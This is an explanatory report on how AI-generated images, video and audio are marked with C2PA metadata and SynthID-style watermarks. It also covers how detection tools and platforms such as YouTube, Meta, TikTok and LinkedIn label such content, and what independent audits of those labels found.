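OpenAI's broadest promise about metadata covered Sora. *Sora is here*, which announced the first public version, stated that all Sora videos came with C2PA metadata. *Launching Sora responsibly* repeated this for Sora 2 on 30 September 2025: "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata".

Scronkfinkle, a user of the online forum LessWrong, tested the claim and published the results in *OpenAI Does Not Appear to be Applying Watermarks Honestly*. At the time, most users could download only videos with a visible Sora watermark. Scronkfinkle checked one such video with two official tools, the Content Credentials website and C2PA's command-line tool, and neither found any metadata. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could also download videos without the visible watermark, and scronkfinkle did find Content Credentials in one of those.

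So OpenAI seems to have used the metadata instead of the visible watermark, although it had promised both. One person ran these tests, using downloads from the Sora website on a Windows computer, so they don't show what happened in the phone app. The results are compatible with those of The Washington Post, whose reporters found credentials in the Sora video they used to test eight platforms in 2025. The two sets of results suggest that some downloads had the metadata and others did not.

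The tester did not think the gap was very dangerous, since free websites let anyone erase C2PA metadata. A visible watermark also arguably tells viewers more than metadata they never see. But most people who repost a video don't erase its metadata, and a platform that labels videos automatically needs something its software can read. Someone could also crop out the visible watermark, losing much of the picture, which would leave the video with neither the watermark nor the metadata.

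The developer version of Sora was a separate gap, since it left out both the metadata and the visible watermark. In the model's system card, *Sora 2*, OpenAI had promised metadata on all assets only for its "first-party" products, meaning its own app and website. The developer version didn't break that promise, but it did break the one in the launch announcement, which covered all Sora videos.

OpenAI repeated the broader claim in *Creating with Sora safely* on 23 March 2026, without mentioning the tests. It closed the Sora app and website on 26 April and planned to end developer access on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI's current list of provenance signals includes none for video, because the company no longer offers Sora.

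### Meta AI's unsigned field

Meta joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president for policy, said then that the company had worked with C2PA to help inform how it labels AI images on its platforms. But when Indicator tested AI-generated content in March 2026, Meta's own generator, Meta AI, marked its images as AI-generated using a simpler method that IPTC had developed for photo metadata.

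Meta AI's method uses the same digital source type vocabulary as C2PA, but writes the value directly into the file's ordinary metadata, alongside fields such as the caption and the photographer's name. OpenAI and Google place it inside a signed credential. Writing to the ordinary field requires no key, certificate or conformance application, and any program that reads photo metadata can find the value.

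The metadata value also offers no protection against forgery. Anyone with a metadata editor can change it, or add it to a genuine photograph to make the photo look AI-generated. Without a signature or hash to check, no one can distinguish Meta's entry from a forged one. Marks under the White House pledge were supposed to identify the service or model, which this value does not do, although other metadata fields can.

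However, the unsigned field is nearly as useful as signed metadata for a platform that only wants to label ordinary AI images. Most uploaders have no reason to forge it, and both kinds of metadata disappear in a screenshot. The practical problem in 2026 was that platforms read different kinds of metadata. IPTC concluded from the audit that LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the unsigned field, while Instagram appeared to do the reverse.

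IPTC therefore advised every AI company to use both methods. This seems right, since the same value can be stored in both places and a C2PA credential typically adds only a few kilobytes to a file. Meta could have added the method its images lacked without waiting for any other platform to change its software, and so could OpenAI and Google, whose images lacked the other one.

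## Invisible watermarks in images, audio and video

A screenshot removes metadata, but an invisible watermark is in the pixels and may survive. Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023, a month after the White House pledge, and by late 2026 several competitors were using it too.

### How one network hides a signal and another finds it

Early invisible watermarks followed hand-written rules, such as changing the least significant bits of certain pixels, and ordinary edits easily scrambled them. Newer systems use two neural networks trained together, an encoder that adds the signal and a decoder that detects it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this.

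The encoder starts only when the image generator has finished. It takes the completed picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixel values. Training goes roughly like this:

1. The encoder adds its signal to a picture.
2. The training software alters the marked picture at random, for example by cropping, rotating, compressing or resizing it. It does the same to pictures without the signal.
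3. The decoder gives each picture a score, which should be high if the signal is there and low if it isn't.
4. The software adjusts both networks to make mistakes rarer, while limiting how much the encoder may change a picture's appearance.

In mathematical terms, the software looks for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random alteration, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes missed watermarks, the second penalizes false alarms, and E averages over many pictures and alterations. The function d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, and ε is the largest difference the developers will tolerate. The decoder works without the original, since someone checking a picture they found online wouldn't have it.

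A larger ε would make the watermark more durable but easier to see. Google's developers compared original and marked pictures side by side, and aimed for a watermark faint enough that they could pick out the marked picture little better than by chance. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images were the hardest to mark invisibly, and the developers note that a company can choose to leave them unmarked.

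The signal can also contain a short message, called the payload. The version of SynthID for partner companies holds 136 bits. That is far too little for an edit history like the one in a C2PA credential, but plenty for a number that identifies the company. Storing more bits makes the watermark harder to hide or easier to damage.

Some other methods build the watermark into the generation process itself, which can avoid any loss of quality. Google chose to add the watermark after the image is generated because it has many models and keeps replacing them. One encoder can mark the output of all of them, and a checker needs one detector rather than one per model. Google can improve the detector at any time, but it can't change the watermark in pictures people have already downloaded, so it has to keep supporting old versions of the watermark.

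For video, SynthID also changes the pixels, and for audio it changes the sound's frequency components, according to the detector's FAQ as described in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

### Misses and false alarms

A picture counts as watermarked if the decoder's score is above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the decoder detects more damaged watermarks but wrongly flags more ordinary photographs. Google DeepMind's researchers set the threshold after training by choosing an acceptable false positive rate and testing the decoder on unmarked pictures.

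The published results are for SynthID-O, the partner version. The researchers applied 30 kinds of alteration to 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and set the detection threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-O performed best overall, followed by WAM, an open-source watermark from Meta.

| Alterations | SynthID-O found | WAM found |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
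| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These results are very good, though Google DeepMind ran the comparison itself. Its researchers chose the alterations and how severe they could be, which probably favours a system they had developed with those alterations in mind.

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% matters when a platform checks every upload. If a platform scanned a million uploads, of which 10,000 contained the watermark, then at the rates in the second row SynthID-O would find 9,972 of them and also flag 990 of the 990,000 unmarked uploads. About 9% of its positive results would be wrong. If 100,000 of the uploads contained the watermark, that share would fall to about 0.9%. Wrongly labelling a photojournalist's picture as AI-generated is arguably worse than missing one AI picture among thousands, so a platform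 has good reason to want a stricter threshold than the one in this test, even if it then misses more watermarked uploads.

Google has disclosed much less about the systems the public uses. Gowal and colleagues give detection rates for SynthID-O but not for the version in Google's products, and their tests cover still images, not video or audio. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents for Google's public detector, whose FAQ acknowledges false alarms "in very rare cases". A journalist therefore can't use the 99.72% figure to judge how often the detector misses a heavily compressed video from Veo.

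### How much Google has marked

In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues put the total at more than ten billion watermarked images and video frames. By May 2026, Google claimed to have watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). The latest count is more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

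Between May and October, Google added about 570 million watermarked images and videos a day. People make a little over one million requests a day to check files in Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. Even if every request concerned a watermarked file, people would be checking about one for every 570 that Google adds. Most viewers will find out about a watermark only if a platform checks for it.

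### Meta's own watermark

Meta signed the same pledge as Google but developed its own watermarks. It published several as open-source software. It also said it was putting an invisible watermark in its generator's images, but as of October 2025 it had no public tool for checking those images.

In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image model that puts a watermark called Content Seal in every picture, and previewed a checking tool. Meta claimed the watermark would survive if someone "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" the image (Yildirim, 2026, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*).

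Reuters tested the claim within days (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*). Its reporters generated 40 pictures with Muse Image and uploaded them to the tool, which recognised all of them. When they cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, the tool missed 22 of the 40 (55%). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

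Because the test used only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Any rate in that range is bad, because people often crop pictures to fit a phone screen or cut out a stranger. The test doesn't show how Content Seal compares with SynthID, because Reuters did not apply the same crops to Google's images.

### Why rivals adopted SynthID

OpenAI took much longer than Google to put an invisible watermark in its images. It announced one for DALL·E 3 but had not released it by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues. It used an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model. On 19 May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and on 31 July it extended this to supported audio.

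Apple, the voice company ElevenLabs, the South Korean internet company Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI have made similar deals to use SynthID, according to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. As of October 2026, Google's public detector did not yet cover Apple or ElevenLabs.

AI companies rarely put a competitor's technology in their main products. OpenAI said it wanted a watermark so that a signal would remain when metadata disappears, but it said much less about why it chose Google's SynthID. One likely reason is convenience. SynthID works on finished pictures from any model, so a partner doesn't have to redesign its generator or show Google how it works. The payload can distinguish between partners, which is how OpenAI's checker can look specifically for watermarks from OpenAI.

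A shared watermark is also more useful than a private one. If six companies each had their own, a platform would have to run six detectors on every upload, and it might skip those of the smaller companies. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run detectors far more often than generators run encoders, so each extra detector adds a lot of computation. This favours the system that is already most common, and Google had a lead of more than two years.

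The EU's AI Act probably explains the timing. Article 50 calls for marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, and metadata alone is hard to call robust. OpenAI added SynthID to audio two days before Article 50 began to apply, and Massin listed the partners in the same post that announced Google would sign the EU's transparency code. The pledge, by contrast, had been in place for almost three years and let companies use metadata alone.

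Because companies share SynthID, OpenAI now depends on a competitor for part of its legal compliance, and anyone who learns to strip or forge the watermarks could do so for several companies' output at once.

### What the checking tools can read

In the second half of the 2023 commitment, each company promised a tool or API for checking whether content came from its own system. OpenAI's first attempt for images, in 2024, was a classifier released only as a research preview. Such a classifier looks for traces that AI generation tends to leave in a picture, so the picture needs no watermark. Gowal and colleagues thought OpenAI's early results looked fragile when pictures were altered in some ways. They also pointed out that even a perfect classifier would not necessarily identify which company's model made the picture, which is what the pledge asked for.

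Google opened its detection tools to the public in stages. Kohli (2025) announced *SynthID Detector* in May 2025 as a website for journalists, media professionals and researchers. That November, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that everyone could check images, and video checks followed in December. Google opened the SynthID Detector website to the general public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

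By then, three of the original signatories had tools for checking media that worked quite differently:

| Tool | Marks it reads | Types of file | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio | Anyone who signs in; daily limits and no bulk checks by software |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials | Images, audio | Public, with an API for developers |
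| Meta's preview tool | Content Seal | Images from Muse Image | Preview |

The differences can produce confusing results. OpenAI's page should recognise an original DALL·E 3 picture from 2024 if its Content Credentials are intact. Google's website will find nothing in the same picture, because OpenAI was not yet using SynthID and the website does not read metadata.

Google bans bulk checks, so a platform can't send all its uploads through the public website and would need another arrangement with Google. OpenAI has offered API access to its checker since July 2026, so other companies can build it into their own systems.

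A positive result is strong evidence that a particular company's AI processed the file, but Google's detector does not distinguish AI-generated pictures from real photographs edited with AI. A satirical picture can also have the same watermark as a fraudulent one, and OpenAI warns on its help page that a match doesn't confirm that an image is accurate, unedited or "presented in the correct context".

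A negative result is much weaker evidence, since the file may have lost its marks. OpenAI notes that one of its own images could also test negative because it came from an unsupported source or was made before OpenAI introduced these marks. Google adds in its FAQ that the file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, and advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence.

How much a negative result should change someone's mind depends mostly on how many generators the detector covers. Suppose 20% of the pictures in someone's feed are AI-generated, and half of those have a watermark the detector can read. If the detector finds no watermark in a picture, the chance that it is AI-generated falls from 20% to about 11%. If 95% of the AI-generated pictures had a readable watermark, the chance would fall to about 1%.

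### Generators outside the pledge

The best survey of coverage is now somewhat old. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators, which they found mainly through Google Search, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each one, using a neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and a prompt for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the companies' documentation and checked the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two invisible watermarks for which they had detectors, Google's and an open-source one. (Google's detector was available to its cloud customers, which was arguably enough to satisfy the pledge's wording.)

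They found a machine-readable mark in the output of 19 generators, or 38%. The results varied widely with who ran the service and whose model it used:

| Type of generator | Tested | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Apps and websites using another company's named model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps and websites that did not name the model | 15 | 3 |

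The 38% figure overstates how widely marking is used in one respect, because five of the 19 generators marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both. Nine generators put a visible notice in the picture, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases for a fee.

Signatories of the White House pledge ran five of the generators under their own names: ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. All five marked their pictures, compared with 14 of the other 45. The pledge itself may have made only a modest difference, however, because the signatories were also large or well-funded companies, most of them with their own models. Of the six non-signatories with their own models, Midjourney, Runway, Ideogram and xAI also marked their output, while Craiyon and Leonardo.Ai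 did not.

Pictures often lacked a watermark when a model was used outside its developer's own service. Stability AI marked pictures from its own website, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark when they used its models through Hugging Face's standard interface. Six other services produced pictures with the open-source watermark but didn't mention it in their documentation, perhaps because they had unknowingly inherited it from a model's default software.

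The survey could have missed some watermarks, since a company can use one without publishing a detector. It also covered only images. Several of the apps were obscure, and counting each generator once gave an app with a few thousand users the same weight as ChatGPT, so the share of AI images with a watermark could have been much higher than 38%.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared seven leading developers. For images, it found that Google used SynthID, Meta used invisible marks that only Meta and its partners could detect, and OpenAI used C2PA metadata. It found no marking at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude did not generate images. The survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, however, found metadata in xAI's images. Its finding is probably more reliable because it was based on inspecting files, while the institute's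 table cites published documents.

Both surveys understate what the largest companies now do, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have since introduced new marks. OpenAI adds SynthID to images made through its API, so apps built on its current image models get the watermark automatically. This closes one of the gaps Rijsbosch and colleagues found, except for customers still using the older ones that OpenAI plans to retire.

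Open models remain the largest gap. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* notes that many open-source and independently trained models still produce unmarked content. SynthID does little to help because it adds the watermark after generation, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can skip that step. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggested that the few developers behind the most popular open models build watermarks into the models, so that output would be marked unless app makers removed the watermark.

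## How platforms decide whether to show a label

Platforms can't rely on marks alone, because many generators add none and ordinary screenshots and uploads destroy others. The largest platforms also ask uploaders whether they used AI and run software that estimates from the content itself whether AI generated it. Each company then applies its own rules about which AI content gets a label, what the label says and how many taps a viewer needs to reach it.

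### From upload to label

YouTube uses all of these signals. When someone uploads a video, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The creator answers Yes or No to a question about AI use in the upload form.
2. YouTube's software checks whether the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or contains C2PA metadata.
3. Detection software looks for other signs of AI, including SynthID watermarks.
4. If the creator's answer and the software's findings conflict, YouTube's rules determine which one counts.
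5. If the AI content is photorealistic, the label goes just below the player or, in Shorts, on the video itself. If the content is animated or otherwise unrealistic, any label goes in the expanded description, which viewers have to open.

Conflicts between a creator's disclosure and an automatic label matter most when the creator is lying. A creator who disagrees with the label can usually remove it by changing their disclosure answer to No. As of October 2026, YouTube's rules don't allow this if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools, the file contains C2PA metadata, or a person at YouTube reviewed the video. In effect, YouTube gives metadata more weight than the creator's answer, and gives that answer more weight than the result from its detection software.

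This order is reasonable for honest creators, since detection software makes mistakes and signed metadata is much better evidence. But someone who strips the metadata and then answers No can overrule the software. YouTube can punish creators who consistently fail to disclose by adding a label by hand, removing videos or suspending them from the programme that shares advertising revenue.

YouTube's rule on metadata is also oddly broad. When YouTube announced automatic labels in May 2026, it made them permanent for files whose C2PA metadata showed that they were "fully generative AI". By October, the rule covered any content containing C2PA metadata. Taken literally, this wording would put a permanent AI label on a genuine interview filmed with a camera that adds C2PA metadata to its files. The wording is probably just imprecise, but Meta made a similar mistake in practice in 2024.

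### What counts as AI content

YouTube requires disclosure when AI has generated or meaningfully altered something that looks real. For example, creators must disclose AI footage of a surfer in Maui used in a travel advertisement, but not an AI-extended backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move. In April 2026, the rules in YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covered realistic people, places and events. YouTube has since extended them to AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video.

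YouTube exempts creators who clone their own voice for a voiceover, but in its April 2026 guidance Meta gave a reel with a realistic AI voiceover as an example of content that needs a label. A creator who posts the same video to both platforms could therefore have to disclose the voiceover on Meta but not on YouTube.

| Platform | Signals | What viewers see | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook | Metadata in still images; disclosure by uploaders; human review in a few cases | "AI info" on the post if AI created the content; details in a menu if AI only edited it | Labels from May 2024; new wording in July 2024; less prominent for edits from September 2024; stricter rules from December 2026 |
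| YouTube | Disclosure, C2PA metadata, SynthID, other detection software | A label by the player or on the Short if photorealistic; otherwise in the description | Disclosure labels from 2024; automatic labels and better placement from May 2026 |
| TikTok | Disclosure, Content Credentials, detection software, its own watermark | A notice that content is AI-generated | Automatic labels from May 2024; its own watermark from late 2025 |
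| LinkedIn | C2PA metadata | A small icon, with details after a tap | Icons from May 2024 |

Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok was the first social media company to agree to label AI content using Content Credentials. In November 2025, TikTok (2025) announced that it would also add an invisible watermark to videos from its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. The watermark lets TikTok recognise a video even if the credentials disappear when someone downloads it, edits it and uploads it again.

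However, only TikTok can read this watermark, so Instagram can't use it to decide whether to label the same video when it is posted there. TikTok could have helped other platforms more by preserving the credentials in downloaded files.

TikTok had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos by November 2025 and, according to C2PA, more than 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026. These totals don't measure what share of TikTok's AI content has a label, and they combine labels that creators added themselves with labels from metadata, watermarks and other methods.

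LinkedIn introduced C2PA icons in the same month that TikTok began labeling content automatically, according to Social Media Today. According to GDPRLocal's *LinkedIn Content Credentials*, the icon appears on images and videos with C2PA data, and tapping it shows details such as who issued the credential, when they signed it and whether AI generated or edited any part of the content. LinkedIn was still gradually rolling out the feature in 2026 and acknowledged that it couldn't identify all AI content.

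LinkedIn's icon shows only that provenance information exists, so it doesn't imply that a photographer used AI. But viewers have to tap it to tell a signed news photograph from a signed AI picture. The icon is closer to what C2PA's founders intended than to an AI label.

Pinterest also reads C2PA metadata, though not every generator's version of it. X signed the Munich accord on election deepfakes, but that did not oblige it to show labels.

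### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta's labels grew out of a dispute over a video edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to loop one moment so that his behaviour looked inappropriate. Meta left it up, and the case went to the Oversight Board, a panel whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta but whose wider recommendations do not.

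The Oversight Board agreed that the clip didn't break Meta's manipulated media policy, which applied only to content altered with AI, but it thought the policy made little sense. It urged Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and instead label it as significantly altered. The Board also wanted the policy to apply however the content was created or altered, according to its *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*.

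Meta began adding "Made with AI" labels in May 2024. It applied them when an uploader disclosed AI use or when its software found a standard AI indicator in an image's metadata. The Oversight Board had asked for labels on content that was significantly altered by any method, but the label Meta could apply automatically depended on whether someone had used AI at all. Meta also created more prominent labels for content with a high risk of deceiving the public, but its staff had to apply those by hand.

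Photographers soon complained that Meta was labeling their real photographs "Made with AI". The photography news site PetaPixel tested this with generative fill, a Photoshop tool that uses AI to replace part of a picture. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that using the tool to remove even a "tiny speck" triggered the label. Removing the same speck with an older tool that added no AI indicator would not have triggered it.

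Meta acknowledged the problem on 1 July 2024, explaining that retouching tools were adding the same industry indicators that its software looked for. It changed the label to "AI info", which people could tap for more detail (PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024)). The new label was less likely to be false but also less informative, since on a picture of a flood it could mean either that the flood never happened or that the photographer had retouched the sky.

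The change also left the same photographs labeled. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that Meta was still treating photographers who used Photoshop like people who generated whole pictures. In September 2024, Meta kept "AI info" on the post if the signals showed that AI had created the content, but moved the information into the post's menu if AI had only modified it.

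This drew the opposite complaint from MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools*, which warned that less prominent labels on manipulated media might mislead users further. The worry is fair, because removing a speck and replacing a politician's face both count as modifying a photograph. Under the new rule, a real photo with a swapped face might have only a line in a menu, even though a fully generated picture of an imaginary garden would have a visible label.

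### Why a mark for AI editing is not proof of AI generation

Photoshop had correctly recorded that someone used an AI tool, and Meta's software had read the marks correctly. The error was in Meta's rule, which treated a picture edited with the help of AI as one made by AI. A more accurate detector would have made the problem slightly worse by finding more of the lightly edited photographs.

Labels mislead more often as AI becomes a normal part of photo editing. If a platform receives four lightly retouched photographs for every fully generated picture, and all five have marks, four out of five "Made with AI" labels will be misleading even if the software reads every file correctly. Misleading labels also give photographers a reason to strip the metadata from their work, which would remove useful provenance information along with the label.

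To avoid this, a platform needs to know both what AI did to the file and whether the result could mislead someone. Metadata can help with the first if the editing program records its actions in enough detail. It helps much less with the second, since a small edit can completely change a picture's meaning. YouTube's rule about "meaningfully" altered content comes closer to what viewers care about, but it depends heavily on creators judging their own work honestly.

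Meta later took a more sensible approach to advertisements made with its own AI tools. If a tool adds a photorealistic AI-generated person, the label appears beside the word "Sponsored" rather than in a menu (Meta, 2025). The rule is based on what a viewer might mistake for reality. It is also easier to apply, because Meta runs the tool and doesn't have to infer from metadata how the ad was made.

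### The Haifa video

Meta's treatment of photographs was too broad, but its treatment of video had a more serious gap. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) examined a video that a Facebook page posted on 15 June 2025, two days after Israel and Iran went to war. The page presented itself as a news source and had 161,000 followers. The video showed ruined buildings and smoke, with text describing it as live footage of the Israeli city of Haifa.

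The video got more than 700,000 views. It had visible flaws, such as unrealistic white birds, and several people commented that it was AI-generated. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. Other Meta software sent it the same day to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. The news agency Agence France-Presse had identified a nearly identical video, apparently first posted on TikTok, as AI-generated.

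Meta had three labels it could have used:

- "AI info", which its software could apply automatically only to still images. For video and audio, it normally depended on the uploader's disclosure.
- "High Risk", for digitally altered content with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply it.
- "High Risk AI", for content that met the same test and had reliable signs of AI. It also needed a decision by the policy teams.

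The uploader had not disclosed AI use, and Meta's policy teams did not look at the post until the Board chose the case. Meta argued that by then too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The Board disagreed and ruled on 10 March 2026 that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. The Board's researchers had found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, none of them labelled.

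The Board also noted that a page pretending to be a news outlet would never have disclosed that its war footage was fake. Voluntary disclosure works for creators willing to be open about AI, but the least honest users skip it. Meta could penalise people who failed to disclose, but told the Board it did so only after repeated failures and when a case reached its specialist teams.

The Board had criticised Meta's labels before. In an earlier case it called Meta's failure to label every copy of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*. This time it made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on 8 May. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, described the replies in Mansour (2026), *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*:

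| What the Board recommended | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Review of dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners to flag it | Already part of its work |
| Content Credentials that users can see; better detection tools; provenance data and watermarks on Meta AI's output | Partly implemented, with more work under consideration |
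| More frequent "High Risk" labels; a public explanation of penalties for failing to disclose | Assessing whether they are feasible |

Mansour was unimpressed, partly because Meta had kept some earlier recommendations under assessment for more than two years. Penalties are unlikely to deter creators who don't know about them, and publishing them should have been an easy recommendation to adopt because Meta had already described them to the Board in general terms.

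Caution about applying the "High Risk AI" label more often is easier to justify, because the label is close to an accusation and Meta could easily attach it to genuine footage of an attack during a war. The Board also worried about people dismissing real events as fake. But Meta had strong evidence about the Haifa video, including the news agency's finding on a nearly identical copy, and didn't need a new detection method to act on it.

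### What viewers do with labels

In *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Meta reported how often its "AI info" label appeared on people's screens over 29 days in October 2024 and how often people interacted with it, such as by tapping for more detail.

| Platform | Times the label appeared | Times people acted on it | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | More than 380 billion | More than 26 million | 1 in 15,000 |
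| Instagram | More than 1 trillion | More than 60 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| Threads | More than 150 million | More than 480,000 | 1 in 300 |

People acted on the label for fewer than 2% of labelled items on Facebook and about 4% on Instagram, though Meta described this engagement as notable relative to the number of labelled items.

Someone can read a label, believe it and scroll on, so these figures don't show that nearly everyone ignored the labels. Meta also counted a view whenever the label appeared, whether or not anyone noticed it. But hardly anyone tapped, which is a problem for any design that requires a tap to see the important information. Viewers got a clear, if sometimes wrong, statement from "Made with AI", but they had to tap "AI info" to learn more about what AI had done.

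Meta's figures also can't show whether the labels changed anyone's beliefs, because there was no comparison group. Experiments are better for that, and in the German experiment with Instagram-style posts, labelled pictures seemed less authentic to participants.

A label saying that AI was used on a picture is useful if the picture is a fake, but less so if it is an honest photograph that someone sharpened with AI. Google raised this problem in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidelines for synthetic media. It recommended prominent labels when deceptive content could do serious harm, but warned that a simple yes-or-no AI label can make it harder for people to judge what is trustworthy (Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*). Google has a commercial interest in people not distrusting everything made with AI,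 but its point is sound, because a genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead people as badly as a fake and would get no AI label.

If a label makes a post less convincing, creators may avoid disclosing even when they have nothing to hide. To reassure them, YouTube promises that disclosure alone won't reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. YouTube can promise this only about its own systems, and viewers may still skip a labelled video. Meta's manipulated media labels did not automatically reduce a post's reach either, although people who tried to share such a post might see a warning first. Some Oversight Board members wanted Meta to stop recommending content labelled "High Risk AI".

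### Meta's stricter rules of December 2026

Meta started with account labels. On 31 August 2026 Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile", after users complained of finding out that people they had thought were real were not (Marketing-Interactive). The old name could have described a human who makes things with AI. Creators still had to switch on the label themselves.

On 2 December Meta announced that people who post realistic AI-generated images, video or audio on Instagram and Facebook must label them, and that it will limit the reach of undisclosed content it detects. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly fail to disclose will no longer be recommended to new audiences. Obviously unreal content and minor edits remain exempt.

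*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) presented the change mainly as tougher enforcement of an existing rule. For still images, the change goes beyond enforcement, because as recently as April Meta did not require people to disclose AI images. The exemption for minor edits also addresses the photographers' 2024 complaint, at least in the policy's wording.

Under the new rule, a creator can lose views on a single undisclosed post, whereas previously they risked little unless they repeatedly failed to disclose. Whether this is enough to persuade creators to disclose depends on how often Meta catches those who don't. As a made-up example, suppose a label reduced a video's reach by 5%, and Meta halved the reach of the undisclosed videos it caught. Disclosing would then get a creator more views on average only if Meta caught more than one in ten undisclosed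 videos. The real penalty may be milder, because a creator can make a post eligible for recommendations again by disclosing after Meta has caught it.

Violations will be hardest to catch in video. In March, Meta could automatically label only still images, and it relied on metadata that anyone can strip. Harrison Dupré doubted that Meta would enforce the rule well because it had already failed to deal with so much realistic AI content.

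Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators request a review. Mistakes will now harm photographers more than they did in 2024, when a wrong label mainly embarrassed them. If Meta mistakes a real picture for undisclosed AI, the photographer will also lose reach until they win a review or agree to label the picture as AI-generated.

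## What tests of the platforms found

The platforms' own totals don't show how much AI content they miss, so journalists and researchers have posted AI-generated files themselves and checked which ones the platforms labeled. The platforms did better in September 2026 than in October 2025, but still missed many files that had readable marks.

### One Sora video on eight platforms

The Washington Post ran the simplest test in October 2025, uploading one Sora video to eight platforms. All eight removed the file's Content Credentials, which included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". Only YouTube showed a notice, in the video's description.

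The failures by TikTok and LinkedIn are worse than the others because both companies had specifically promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta and Pinterest had mentioned only images, so they might have done better if the Post had uploaded a picture instead of a video. Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard.

OpenAI had also put an invisible watermark in its Sora videos, but only OpenAI could use the detector at the time, so the platforms could not have used the watermark to identify the videos after discarding the metadata.

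### Indicator's two audits

Indicator published a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%.

Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. This is hard to excuse, because they own both the generator and the platform and need no one else's cooperation. TikTok labelled content from its in-app tool but none of the other AI videos.

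For the second audit, published on 18 March 2026, Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%).

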